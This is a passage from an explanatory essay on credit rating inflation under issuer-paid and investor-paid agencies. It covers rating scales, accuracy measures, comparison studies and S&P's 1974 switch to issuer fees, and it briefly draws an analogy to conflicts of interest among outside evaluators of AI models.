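# Issuer-Paid and Investor-Paid Credit Ratings as a Test for Rating Inflation, and What the Test Offers for AI Evaluators

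## Who pays for credit ratings, and what rating inflation means

A credit rating is a graded opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The borrower, which may be a company, a bank, a city or a national government, is called the issuer because it raises money by issuing bonds or notes. Firms called credit rating agencies produce the ratings. Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business, and all three charge the issuers they rate. A few smaller agencies charge the investors who use the ratings.

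A credit rating agency that depends on issuers' fees has a reason to rate issuers generously, since a disappointed issuer can take its business elsewhere. Whether agencies do this is harder to establish, and finance researchers have mostly tested it by comparing the ratings of issuer-paid agencies with those of investor-paid ones. Some outside evaluators of AI models take money, free computing or privileged access from the developers they assess, so the same methods may help test whether their reports are too favorable.

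### The rating scale

S&P's scale runs from AAA, the best grade, down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Plus and minus signs split most of the letter categories into three, so BBB+ is just above BBB and BBB- is just below it. Each step on the scale is called a notch. The grades are relative. S&P considers an AA bond less likely to default than a BBB bond, but neither grade stands for a particular probability of default, as S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) explains.

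To compare agencies, researchers turn the letters into whole numbers, one per notch. Some count down from the top and others up from the bottom. Here a higher number means a better grade, with D as 1 and AAA as 22, which puts BBB- at 13 and BB+ at 12. The arithmetic treats every notch as the same size, and in terms of risk the notches are nothing like the same size. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives the share of companies at each grade that defaulted within a year, averaged over 1981 to 2024:

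| Grade | Number | Average one-year default rate |
|---|---|---|
| A- | 16 | 0.06% |
| BBB+ | 15 | 0.11% |
| BBB | 14 | 0.19% |
| BBB- | 13 | 0.22% |
| BB+ | 12 | 0.44% |
| BB | 11 | 0.64% |
| BB- | 10 | 1.10% |
| B+ | 9 | 1.96% |
| B | 8 | 5.27% |
| B- | 7 | 8.07% |

Moving from BBB to BBB- adds 0.03 percentage points of default risk, while moving from B+ to B adds 3.31, about a hundred times as much. If one agency's grades are half a notch higher on average, the practical meaning therefore depends a good deal on where the rated companies fall on the scale.

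The table also shows why researchers seldom settle a dispute over a single grade by waiting to see which companies default. In a typical year, about two in a thousand companies rated BBB- default, compared with about four in a thousand rated BB+, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Researchers therefore tend to judge a rating against another agency's rating of the same company. That other agency is called the benchmark rater.

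The most important boundary on the rating scale is between investment grade, which covers grades of BBB- and above, and speculative grade, or junk, which covers everything below. "Investment grade" originally described bonds that bank regulators thought suitable for financial institutions, and much of the boundary's importance still comes from regulation. The first American rule of this kind dates from 1931, when the supervisor of national banks let banks carry highly rated bonds at book value but made them mark lower-rated bonds down to market value, according to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024). Rules for insurers, pension funds and money market funds followed over the next decades.

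The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but it did not bind the states, which regulate insurance. State insurance regulators still use ratings to judge how risky an insurer's investments are, according to their association, the NAIC (2026). A company that slips from BBB- to BB+, and so out of investment grade, therefore risks suddenly losing some of its bond buyers, even if its business has barely changed, and has to offer the remaining buyers a higher interest rate. This gives issuers a strong reason to want the higher of these two ratings. Some investors want it too, since an insurer that already owns the bond would much rather it stayed investment grade.

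### How issuers came to pay

For their first sixty years, investors paid for bond ratings. John Moody published the first ones in April 1909, in a book that sorted nearly 1,300 railroad bonds into grades from Aaa to E. He worked mainly from public accounts, charged the railroads nothing and carried no advertisements. As Bernstein and colleagues recount, Poor's followed with its own grades in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1923, and all of them sold the grades to investors, as Moody had. (Poor's and Standard Statistics later merged into Standard and Poor's.)

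Moody's began charging issuers in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) dates the same change at S&P to July 1974, and uses the four-year lag to test whether S&P's grades rose once issuers were paying.

The reasons the agencies switched are less certain than the timing. One proposed explanation is the spread of photocopying. An agency that sells a ratings manual earns nothing from people who copy a subscriber's pages, and by 1970 copying had become quick and cheap. In *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow to describe the underlying problem. A buyer can hardly judge the worth of information before seeing it, and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. Charging the issuer avoids this problem because the issuer wants as many people as possible to see a good rating.

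The other usual explanation is regulation. Once banks and insurers had reasons to hold highly rated bonds, an issuer that wanted their money needed a rating, so the agencies could charge issuers for one. Neither explanation accounts very well for when the agencies switched. Regulators had been using ratings since 1931, and cheap copying hurt plenty of other publishers who went on charging their readers. Probably both played a part. The reason for the switch has some bearing on research, because comparing ratings before and after a switch works best when the switch had nothing to do with how risky the bonds were.

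The issuer-paid model has more advantages than its critics tend to admit. Because issuers pay, S&P can publish its current ratings for free, whereas subscribers to investor-paid agencies tend to be large institutions. Sangiorgi and Spatt add that an investor-paid agency profits from keeping market prices uninformative, because investors have more reason to buy information when prices reveal little. On balance, they see several advantages in letting issuers pay.

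*The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns of conflicts of interest under both payment models. An issuer-paid agency may raise grades to win or keep clients, and an investor-paid agency may hear from subscribers who want high or low grades, depending on what they own. S&P addresses the conflict in the issuer-paid model by keeping staff who negotiate fees off the committees that vote on ratings.

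### The investor-paid agencies

A few agencies kept charging investors or began to later. In testimony to the US Senate, White (2009) counted three small ones among the nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs), the agencies registered with the SEC. At least two subscriber-paid agencies have since moved towards charging issuers, as Moody's did. LACE Financial and Realpoint changed owners in 2010, and their successors made this shift, according to an SEC (2026) order about a third agency, Egan-Jones.

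American research on investor-paid ratings relies heavily on Egan-Jones, an NRSRO since 2007 that now also sells private ratings at clients' request. The other American agency researchers have used is Rapid Ratings, a small firm funded by subscriptions. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) cites a comparison of Rapid Ratings' grades with Moody's.

In China, the usual benchmark is China Bond Rating, a government-backed agency. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* (2022), for instance, uses China Bond Rating's independent ratings to judge the quality of ratings from Chinese issuer-paid agencies. China may soon provide more evidence. Caixin Global's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that leading agencies, with about 70% of the market, have been testing a move from issuer fees to investor fees, the reverse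 of the American switch.

Three agencies are a weak basis for conclusions about a payment model, because anything unusual about Egan-Jones's methods, staff or risk tolerance looks the same in the data as an effect of being investor-paid.

### What counts as inflation

An agency inflates a rating when it gives a higher grade than it would have given, on the same information, if the payer had not mattered. That hypothetical grade can't be observed, so researchers have to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the grade another agency gave the same company, but two agencies can disagree for reasons unrelated to money.

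To begin with, they may be using different scales. Some agencies grade only the chance that a borrower will default, while others also consider how much investors would lose if it did. The letters look alike all the same. An agency may also simply be milder than its rivals, with every client and for no commercial reason. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found S&P stricter than Egan-Jones and Fitch less strict, although issuers pay both S&P and Fitch. Strictness evidently varies a lot among agencies with the same kind of payer. (It remains possible that Fitch gives in to its clients more than S&P does, which is one reason a ranking of agencies by strictness cannot settle the matter.)

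Slow revisions can also make an agency appear to inflate its grades. Some agencies aim for stable grades and look past short-term trouble, while others revise quickly. When a company is in decline, the slow agency's grade is too high for a while, so it looks inflated if checked during that time. Slowness is common. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite a finding that about three quarters of a typical bond's price adjustment to a downgrade comes before the agency announces it. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve favouring anyone. In their model, the contract that best rewards a careful first grade pays little for correcting a wrong one, so the agency puts too little work into corrections. In principle, slowness can be told apart from inflation by looking at recovering companies, because a slow agency should look too harsh on them and an inflating agency should not.

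Agencies also make honest mistakes. A rating is a forecast made by people with limited time, and it can turn out too high or too low. Who pays may affect how many mistakes an agency makes. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh model an agency whose effort nobody can observe, and find that it works less hard, and so makes larger errors, when the issuer orders the rating than when investors do. But investors in the model order ratings too often, so having issuers pay can still be better overall. Errors that come from having worse information than the agency could have gathered are not inflation, which means grading above what the agency's own information supports.

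Rating shopping is the hardest of these to keep apart from inflation, because it really does push published grades upwards and the issuer really is behind it. Suppose two honest agencies each miss the right grade by one notch, up or down with equal probability and independently of each other. An issuer asks both for a preliminary grade and publishes the better one. A grade that is too low appears only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the published grade is a notch too high. On average it is half a notch too high:

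¾ × (+1) + ¼ × (−1) = +½

Sangiorgi and Spatt distinguish ratings shopping from inflation by the agency itself. Under shopping, each assessment is unbiased, and the bias comes from the issuer's choice of which ratings to disclose. Requiring disclosure of every preliminary rating would remove that bias, but it would not correct a preliminary rating that the agency had inflated.

Issuers also select in less visible ways. A company that expects a poor grade may never ask for one, and this alone is enough to make the ratings that issuers buy higher on average than those that agencies issue unasked. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh report that Fitch is more likely to rate a bond when Moody's and S&P have given it relatively low grades. Bonds with a Fitch rating are therefore an unusual sample.

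### Taking a gap apart

Let agency A be issuer-paid and agency B investor-paid, and let both rate the same company. The gap between them, counted in notches, is a sum:

gap = A's rating − B's rating = scale + information + timing + selection + payer effect + noise

Each term is a difference between the two agencies and is positive when it raises A's grade relative to B's. Noise is honest error that averages out over many companies. Selection is error that remains in the average because somebody chose which ratings would exist or become public. It can be detected only across a sample, because in any one company it looks just like noise.

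The payer effect includes pressure on either agency. If A raises its grade by one notch to please issuers and B raises its grade by one notch to please the insurers who subscribe to it, the payer effect on the gap is zero, though both grades are too high. Studies that use the gap to measure A's inflation therefore have to assume that B is neutral. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, does this when it uses the difference between S&P's and Egan-Jones's grades as such a measure.

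Payment can also affect the rating through the other terms in the sum above. It may give the agency better access to the company or lead the agency to put in less effort, and both change the information the agency has. These effects therefore belong under information, and the payer effect includes only payment's direct influence on the grade. A study that measures the total effect of payment provides useful evidence about payment models but does not isolate inflation.

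A gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings reveals little by itself. In an invented example, issuer-paid agency A rates Northway Freight BBB, and investor-paid agency B rates it one notch lower, at BBB-. A's whole scale is one notch more lenient than B's, and A has seen a signed but unannounced contract that is worth another notch. Northway has also just had a good half-year, for which B has already raised its rating by a notch while A waits for confirmation. Together, these differences explain the whole one-notch gap, and A would have published the same BBB whoever was paying.

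Both agencies rate Calder Mills BBB- on identical scales. Both have read the company's public accounts, but Calder's managers have also told A in confidence that their largest customer is leaving. Given that information, A's honest grade would be BB+, which is junk. A publishes BBB- anyway because it does not want to lose Calder's business.

| Term | Northway Freight | Calder Mills |
|---|---|---|
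| Scale | +1 | 0 |
| Information | +1 | −1 |
| Timing | −1 | 0 |
| Selection | 0 | 0 |
| Payer effect | 0 | +1 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 |
| **Gap** | **+1** | **0** |

A researcher who equated the gap with inflation would accuse A over Northway and clear it over Calder, and would be wrong both times.

Clever study design can remove some of the terms. A constant difference in scale cancels out when a researcher measures how the gap changes over time instead of how large it is, which is much of the appeal of studying S&P's change of payer in 1974. Calder's case is harder because the bad news is confidential and the two grades agree, so comparing them would not reveal it.

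### Who sees confidential information

Issuer-paid agencies' best innocent explanation for disagreeing with other agencies is that they have more information. Their analysts meet the company's management and may receive material that the public never sees, such as plans and forecasts. S&P Global Ratings lists this access among the features of the issuer-paid model and notes that agencies funded by subscriptions may have less of it. This is mostly because a company that orders a rating wants the agency to know whatever might improve it. The company has no obligation to an agency that rates it uninvited, and may prefer not to help.

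For a decade, the law widened the gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies in access to confidential company news. Regulation FD, an SEC rule of 2000, stops companies from giving important news to selected market professionals before the public has it. Rating agencies were exempt until Dodd-Frank removed the exemption in 2010, but only if their ratings were publicly available, a condition that an agency selling ratings to subscribers would struggle to meet. Issuer-paid agencies can still receive confidential news without the exemption, because a company may share it with someone who agrees to keep it confidential.

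Better information can explain why one agency's ratings are persistently higher on average than another's, because notches are not equal steps in default risk. Private information can be good or bad, so across many companies its effects on estimated default probabilities should cancel out, provided companies do not share only the good information. Its effects on ratings measured in notches may not. Suppose a group of companies all look the same from outside, but half have a true default risk of 0.22%, which corresponds to BBB-, and half have a risk of 1.96%, which corresponds to B+. An agency with only public information sees an average risk of 1.09% and rates them all BB-, or 10 on the numerical scale. An agency that can tell them apart rates half of them 13 and the other half 9, for an average of 11. The better-informed agency rates the group one notch higher on average, even though it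 is unbiased and both agencies agree on the group's overall risk.

That example sorts the companies far more sharply than any real analyst could, so the true effect must be smaller. How much smaller depends on how much agencies learn in private, and public facts seem to explain most of the differences in ratings. Bernstein and colleagues found that a few simple measures from published accounts and market prices accounted for more than 80% of the variation in Moody's 1909 grades between railroads, and they cite evidence that modern ratings are also highly predictable from a small set of company characteristics. This limits how much private information can affect ratings. But it isn't evidence against inflation, because if an agency raised every grade by one notch, public facts would predict its ratings just as well.

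## Side-by-side comparisons: grades, speed and later defaults

The simplest way to look for a payer effect is to compare the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency give the same companies. If the companies differed, an agency with safer clients would look generous. Researchers can check which agency grades lower, which changes its ratings first when a company's fortunes change, and whose low grades more often come before defaults. These studies disagree about which payment model does better, and the answer depends a good deal on which issuer-paid agency they examine.

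### Which agency is stricter

If issuers' fees inflate ratings, Egan-Jones should grade the same companies lower than Moody's, S&P and Fitch do. Its letter grades are meant to be comparable with S&P's. Badoer and colleagues note that the two agencies share a long-term scale, define their ratings in the same way and try to look past the business cycle. These shared definitions reduce differences in scale but don't eliminate them, because analysts can still apply the same definition more or less severely.

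Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, compared Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with each of the three big issuer-paid agencies. Their 2013 working paper, which has the same title, covers July 1997 to December 2007 and gives the average grade each agency moved a company to when it changed a rating. Egan-Jones's average was close to BBB-. For Moody's and S&P it was about a notch lower, around BB+, and for Fitch the difference was smaller. If anything, Egan-Jones was more lenient than the issuer-paid agencies.

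These averages count each rating change separately, so a company that Egan-Jones downgraded five times before it went bankrupt enters the average five times. Egan-Jones made 3,397 changes to companies that S&P also rated, while S&P made 1,504. The averages are weak evidence on their own, though they match S&P's place in Qin and Zhou's ranking of the agencies by strictness, but not Fitch's.

An agency can inflate its ratings and still be stricter than a competitor. Suppose S&P's honest standard is a full notch tougher than Egan-Jones's, and S&P gives every paying client half a notch extra. Its published grades would still be half a notch below Egan-Jones's. Finding that S&P is stricter therefore rules out a payer effect large enough to outweigh the other differences between the two agencies, but not a smaller one.

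### Which agency moves first

Critics mainly accused the issuer-paid agencies of being too slow after the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom in 2002. The later case of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was even starker. Berwart and colleagues recount that Moody's put Lehman's A2 rating (its equivalent of A) under review on 10 September 2008. Five days later, when Lehman filed for bankruptcy, Moody's cut the rating by ten notches in one step.

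Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman (2006), in *Differential properties in the ratings of certified versus non-certified bond-rating agencies*, matched Egan-Jones's ratings with Moody's from July 1996 to June 2002. Egan-Jones tended to move first, by up to six months for upgrades and by one to four months for downgrades. LaPlante (2005), who described the research for Stanford's business school, adds that Egan-Jones's ratings tracked stock and bond returns more closely, while Moody's were better at reflecting negative news, explaining junk-bond yields and predicting default. An agency can downgrade earlier and still predict default less well if it also downgrades many companies that recover.

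Large investors have good reason to dislike such false starts, because many must sell a bond once it falls out of investment grade. If an agency cuts a company from BBB- to BB+ in March and reverses itself in September, a fund that follows this rule sells after the downgrade, buys back after the upgrade and pays trading costs both times. Mark Soliman, one of the three researchers, told LaPlante that institutional investors "can't handle that kind of volatility". More recent ratings show the same trade-off. Qin and Zhou found that Egan-Jones updates its ratings more often than the issuer-paid agencies and makes fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but is also more likely to reverse itself.

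Moody's lagged Egan-Jones by longer on upgrades than on downgrades. If Moody's had been delaying downgrades to please issuers, it should still have upgraded quickly, so this is fairly good evidence that its delays weren't mainly favours to issuers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the lag is measured against Egan-Jones, which may have had its own reasons to upgrade quickly.

Besides being paid by different parties, the two agencies also differed in official standing. Regulators and bond contracts relied on Moody's ratings, while Egan-Jones's served only as advice. Beaver and colleagues built their study around this difference in certification. If an agency's downgrade can force investors to sell a bond, the agency has reason to wait until it is sure, whoever pays its fees.

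Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, used the SEC's certification of Egan-Jones in December 2007 to test whether official status changes how an agency rates, with Moody's as the benchmark. Egan-Jones's ratings remained timelier than Moody's afterwards, so lack of certification probably hadn't made it fast. Certification could still explain why Moody's was slow, because investors and regulators had spent decades writing Moody's grades into their rules, and Egan-Jones didn't acquire that role when the SEC registered it.

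### Allowing for a preference for stability

In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's ratings with those of Rapid Ratings, which investors pay for. Moody's ratings were less volatile and slower to identify default risk. Moody's clients and users may want stable ratings, and a fair test of speed should allow for that. The researchers tried to do so by controlling for Moody's aversion to volatility, and Moody's ratings still lagged.

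A simple version of such a control would filter the fast agency's ratings, keeping only the changes that the agency confirms a quarter later. The filtered ratings would be steadier but would arrive later. If Moody's ratings arrived later still, a preference for stability couldn't explain the extra delay. The cause would have to be something else, such as less effort, a slower method or reluctance to upset a client.

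Cornaggia and Cornaggia also estimated the losses that investors could have avoided by acting on Rapid Ratings' signals, which they treat as a cost of basing regulation and contracts on issuer-paid ratings. For example, if a bond trades at 80 cents on the dollar when Rapid Ratings downgrades it and at 50 cents when Moody's does, an investor who sells at the first downgrade rather than the second saves 30 cents. But the buyer at 80 cents takes that loss instead, so these savings overstate what investors as a group would gain from faster ratings. A full account would also subtract what investors would lose by selling bonds that later recovered.

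Rapid Ratings' advantage is hard to attribute to who pays, because the two agencies work so differently. In a letter to the SEC, Rapid Ratings (2008) said its ratings come from proprietary quantitative models that use only companies' past financial information. Moody's relies on analysts and committees. Rapid Ratings can rerun its models as soon as new accounts come out, while Moody's has to convene a committee, and this would be true whoever paid them.

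### How the lead weakened after 2002

Berwart and colleagues asked whether Egan-Jones's lead continued after Congress and the SEC began to press the issuer-paid agencies. They used Granger causality, a standard statistical definition of leading. Under this definition, one agency leads another if its past rating changes help predict the other's next change, beyond what the other's own past changes predict. Two agencies can lead each other if each sometimes moves first.

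The comparison with Fitch shows the change most clearly. From July 1997 to June 2002, Egan-Jones's rating changes over the previous six months helped to predict Fitch's, but not the reverse. From July 2002 to December 2007, each agency's changes helped to predict the other's, though Fitch's were still much weaker predictors. The same two-way pattern held between Egan-Jones and both Moody's and S&P after 2002.

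For S&P and Moody's, however, the relationship was already partly two-way. In the 2013 working paper, S&P's downgrades predicted Egan-Jones's before 2002, and Moody's rating changes did too, though less strongly. Beaver and colleagues had found that Egan-Jones led Moody's and not the reverse over nearly the same years. The findings may differ because Beaver and colleagues took their ratings from a different database and started a year earlier. A result that depends on details like these is not very solid, and "turned two-way after 2002" describes Fitch better than the other two.

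Egan-Jones's remaining lead was mostly in upgrades. Over the whole decade, counting only statistically significant effects, a past upgrade by Egan-Jones raised the probability of an upgrade by an issuer-paid agency by 10.5 percentage points on average, while a past upgrade by an issuer-paid agency raised the probability of an upgrade by Egan-Jones by 7.7 points. For downgrades, the figures were nearly even, at 9.0 and 8.2. This pattern is again hard to reconcile with the idea that issuer-paid agencies rush to please their clients.

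The researchers credit tighter regulation for the issuer-paid agencies' improvement. They estimated from the data when each relationship changed, and got July 2003 for Fitch and for Moody's (as followers of Egan-Jones), a few months after congressional hearings, and early 2007 for S&P. Each date follows some reform, but Congress passed major laws affecting rating agencies in 2002 and 2006 and held hearings in between, so almost any date in the period would have too. Embarrassment over Enron and WorldCom could also have had the same effect without any new law.

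Berwart and colleagues provide better evidence on why the formal ratings were slow. Agencies also publish outlooks and watch lists, which warn that a rating may soon change. When the study counted these warnings along with rating changes, negative actions by Moody's and by S&P both predicted and followed those by Egan-Jones, before and after 2002. So the issuer-paid agencies had often noticed the trouble and warned about it, but delayed the downgrade. The delay could equally well have been meant to spare bondholders a forced sale or to spare the client a higher interest rate.

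### What market reactions add

If a downgrade gives investors new information, the company's share price should fall. Berwart and colleagues looked at rating changes made when no other agency had changed its rating in the previous month. Among companies that Fitch also rated, shares fell 3.82% on the day of an Egan-Jones downgrade, after adjusting for market movements. They fell 2.23% on the day of a Fitch downgrade, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Egan-Jones's downgrades also moved prices more than those of Moody's and S&P. In the 2019 version of the paper, Berwart and colleagues added data from after Egan-Jones became an NRSRO and reported that some of the differences in speed and market impact had been fading.

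Qin and Zhou, by contrast, found that the market responded more strongly to issuer-paid rating changes. Some of the conflict could be because the differences faded over time, but price reactions are a poor measure of rating quality in any case. LaPlante reports that Egan-Jones appeared to change its ratings just as new information about a company reached the market, so shares may fall on the day of a downgrade because of the news and not the rating. A downgrade by S&P, an issuer-paid agency, can force some investors to sell, so it can move prices even if everyone already knew the company was in trouble.

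### When the bad news is hidden

Egan-Jones's speed comes from reacting quickly to public information, which doesn't help when a company is lying. *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (Huang and Wang, 2025) summarises a study by Huang, Wang and Pepa Kraft of 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated. On average, S&P took its first negative action 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did.

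The researchers then added each agency's negative actions to a statistical model that predicted fraud from accounting figures, share returns and other public signals. The model alone classified 54% of companies correctly. Adding S&P's actions raised correct classifications by 2.5% and reduced the share of frauds that the model missed. Adding Egan-Jones's actions raised them by 1.01% and slightly increased the share of frauds missed. The gains are small and the model is weak, but the actions of S&P, the issuer-paid agency, improved it more.

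Huang and Wang attribute S&P's earlier warnings to its confidential access to the companies that hire it. If they are right, being paid by issuers gives an agency better information but may also worsen the payer effect. The study doesn't show how large either effect is. S&P might have warned even earlier with the same access and no fee to lose. S&P got better at detecting fraud after 2008, when the law exposed agencies to more liability, but Egan-Jones didn't. This suggests that S&P had not been fully using the information available to it, though it doesn't show whether the reason was deference to clients or lack of effort.

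### How researchers score accuracy

Strictness and speed are useful only if the low grades go to the companies more likely to default. Suppose an agency rates ten companies and two of them default within a year. The third column of the table shows the same agency after it raises every grade by one notch.

| Company | Honest grade | Every grade raised one notch | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A- | A | no |
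| 2 | BBB+ | A- | no |
| 3 | BBB | BBB+ | no |
| 4 | BBB- | BBB | no |
| 5 | BB+ | BBB- | no |
| 6 | BB | BB+ | no |
| 7 | BB- | BB | yes |
| 8 | B+ | BB- | no |
| 9 | B | B+ | no |
| 10 | B- | B | yes |

If any honest grade of BB- or lower counts as a warning, the agency has warned about companies 7, 8, 9 and 10. Both defaulters are among them, so the hit rate is 100%. Two of the eight survivors are too, so the false alarm rate is 25%. Lowering the threshold to B+ excludes company 7, one of the defaulters, so the hit rate drops to 50% while the false alarm rate stays at 25%. Raising it to BB+, so that every junk grade counts as a warning, keeps the hit rate at 100% but doubles the false alarm rate to 50%.

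Since the choice of line is arbitrary, researchers usually want a single score that covers all possible lines, such as the accuracy ratio. One way to compute it is to pair each defaulter with each survivor, which gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs here, and count a pair as correct if the defaulter had the lower grade. Company 10 ranks below all eight survivors, so all eight of its pairs are correct. Company 7 ranks below six survivors but above companies 8 and 9, so six of its pairs are correct and two are wrong.

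accuracy ratio = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) ÷ all pairs = (14 − 2) ÷ 16 = 0.75

Ties count as neither correct nor wrong. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random grades score about 0. Real agencies do well on this measure. Credit Benchmark's *Discriminatory Power of Consensus Ratings*, a data vendor's comparison of its own ratings with S&P's, puts S&P's average ratio between July 2015 and June 2025 at 0.91 for defaults within one year and 0.85 for defaults within three. (The study calls it the Gini ratio.)

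Side-by-side comparisons don't consistently favor either payment model. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that Rapid Ratings ranked companies' credit risk better than Moody's did. Qin and Zhou found S&P more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch's accuracy was similar to Egan-Jones's or lower. The investment writer Klement reproduces their curves of hit rates against false alarms, which show that S&P had more hits than Egan-Jones for the same number of false alarms, over both one year and three.

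### Why the accuracy ratio misses uniform inflation

The accuracy ratio depends only on the order in which an agency ranks companies. If the agency raises every grade by one notch, the order and all sixteen comparisons stay the same, so the ratio is 0.75 for both columns of grades in the table. An agency could therefore inflate all its clients' grades equally without lowering its score.

Favours to particular companies do change the ratio, though not always in the direction one would expect.

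| What the agency does | Accuracy ratio | Hit rate (BB- or lower) | False alarm rate (BB- or lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades honestly | 0.75 | 100% | 25% |
| Raises every grade one notch | 0.75 | 50% | 25% |
| Raises only company 7 three notches | 0.44 | 50% | 25% |
| Raises only company 8 three notches | 0.88 | 100% | 12.5% |

Raising the rating of company 7, which defaults, lowers the accuracy ratio sharply, while raising that of company 8, which happens to survive, improves it. Over many companies such luck should even out, and favouring some clients over others should make the ranking worse. But the accuracy ratio can detect the effect of who pays only where that effect differs between companies. If all issuers pay and the agency is equally lenient with all of them, the ratio doesn't change.

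Hit rates at a fixed line do respond to uniform inflation, as the second row shows. *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) separates relative accuracy, which is about ranking, from absolute accuracy, which counts missed defaults and false alarms. Relative accuracy rose clearly after the financial crisis, but the evidence on absolute accuracy was mixed between improvement and no change. A researcher who looked only at ranking would have overstated the agencies' improvement.

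The most direct check on uniform inflation is to compare two agencies' default rates within each grade. If an agency with S&P's standards raised every grade by one notch, its BBB- group would consist of companies previously rated BB+, and the group's annual default rate would double from 0.22% to 0.44%. The comparison must cover the same years for both agencies, because default rates in every grade rise in recessions. Researchers have also compared kinds of bonds this way. A study of Moody's ratings, summarised in the Review of Finance, found that a given letter does not mean the same thing from one asset class to another.

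The difficulty is that the default test requires many companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 0.22% and 0.44%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly 11,000 company-years in each group. Egan-Jones rates a little over 1,300 companies, according to Berwart and colleagues. If a tenth of them were rated BBB-, collecting that many observations would take more than eighty years. Distinguishing B+ from B, where the default rates are 1.96% and 5.27%, would take about 500 company-years, or four years' worth of data. Defaults come in clusters, so the true requirements are higher. The default test therefore has almost no power at the boundary between BBB- and BB+, which is the one issuers care about most.

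If S&P's BBB- companies defaulted more often than Egan-Jones's, S&P's grade would be the more generous one, but the default rates wouldn't show whether S&P used a more lenient scale or softened its opinions. A narrower version of the test looks at companies that S&P rates higher than Egan-Jones does, which Badoer and colleagues classify as overrated. This version can't show what caused the disagreement either.

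### Agencies with the same payer disagree

Qin and Zhou found opposite results for S&P and Fitch, which are hard to explain by payment alone because both agencies charge issuers. A researcher with data only on S&P might have concluded that issuers' fees make ratings tougher and better, while one with data only on Fitch might have concluded that they make ratings softer and no better.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that S&P's grades average 0.3 notches below Egan-Jones's, that Fitch's average 0.4 notches above Egan-Jones's, and that issuers' fees raise both agencies' grades by the same amount. The fees then can't explain any of the 0.7-notch difference between S&P and Fitch, which must come from scale, information, timing and selection. That difference is larger than either agency's gap with Egan-Jones, so neither gap is a reliable measure of the payment model's effect.

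Fees might not affect every agency equally. Between 2002 and 2007, Moody's and S&P both rated virtually all the corporate bonds in a sample collected by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), while Fitch rated between 40% and 60% of them. An issuer can more easily do without Fitch, so Fitch may have more reason to please issuers. If so, fees could still make grades more lenient, but the effect would depend on how replaceable an agency is as well as on who pays it. Selection may also explain part of the contrast, since the companies that buy a Fitch rating are an unusual group.

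Ownership may also explain rating inflation. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou examine whether Moody's standards changed relative to S&P's after Moody's went public. They quote a former managing director who said its culture moved from that of an academic department towards the pursuit of revenue. Issuers paid Moody's both before and after the listing, so if its standards did slip, the payment model alone can't be the reason.

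The agencies' habits in changing ratings match the payment model more closely than their strictness or accuracy does. Qin and Zhou found that the three issuer-paid agencies change their ratings in similar ways, and that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, is the exception. This could be a coincidence rather than an effect of payment on speed. If one of the four agencies had unusual habits for reasons unrelated to payment, there would be a one in four chance that it was the investor-paid one.

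Comparing agencies side by side deals with noise, and the lag on upgrades can be used to recognise differences in timing. But the comparison can't separate scale, information, selection and the payer effect, even with more companies or more years of data. If the agencies' standards and payers never change, a constant difference in scale looks the same in the data as a constant payer effect. Telling these two apart requires an agency whose payer changes while its scale stays the same.

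## Standard and Poor's 1974 switch from investor fees to issuer fees

In July 1974, S&P began charging companies for rating their bonds, four years after Moody's did. Comparing S&P's ratings before and after the switch is a better test than comparing S&P with Egan-Jones, because both sets of ratings come from the same firm. Anything about S&P that stayed the same, such as a generally strict reading of company accounts, can't explain why its grades rose. Researchers could in principle use the same method to study an AI evaluator that began taking developers' money.

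Comparing Standard and Poor's ratings before and after the switch isn't enough, because companies selling bonds in 1975 were in a different financial condition from those selling bonds in 1973, and an honest agency's average grade would have changed too. The test therefore needs a second agency that rated the same bonds and didn't change who paid it in those years, and Moody's roughly fits that description.

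### What Jiang, Stanford and Xie found

Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Until July 1974, only Moody's charged issuers, and its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

The average rise was about 20% of a full rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a letter, such as from BBB to A, and the other four had not changed. That is a little over half a notch on today's scale, but S&P used only whole letters before 1974.

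The researchers estimated that issuers saved roughly 10 basis points of yield, or a tenth of a percentage point. That was $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million. If one bond in five moved up a full letter, those issuers saved about half a percentage point in interest, or around $255,000 a year each, and the rest saved nothing. The money came from the bondholders, who accepted a lower return and were overcharged only if the higher grades were wrong.

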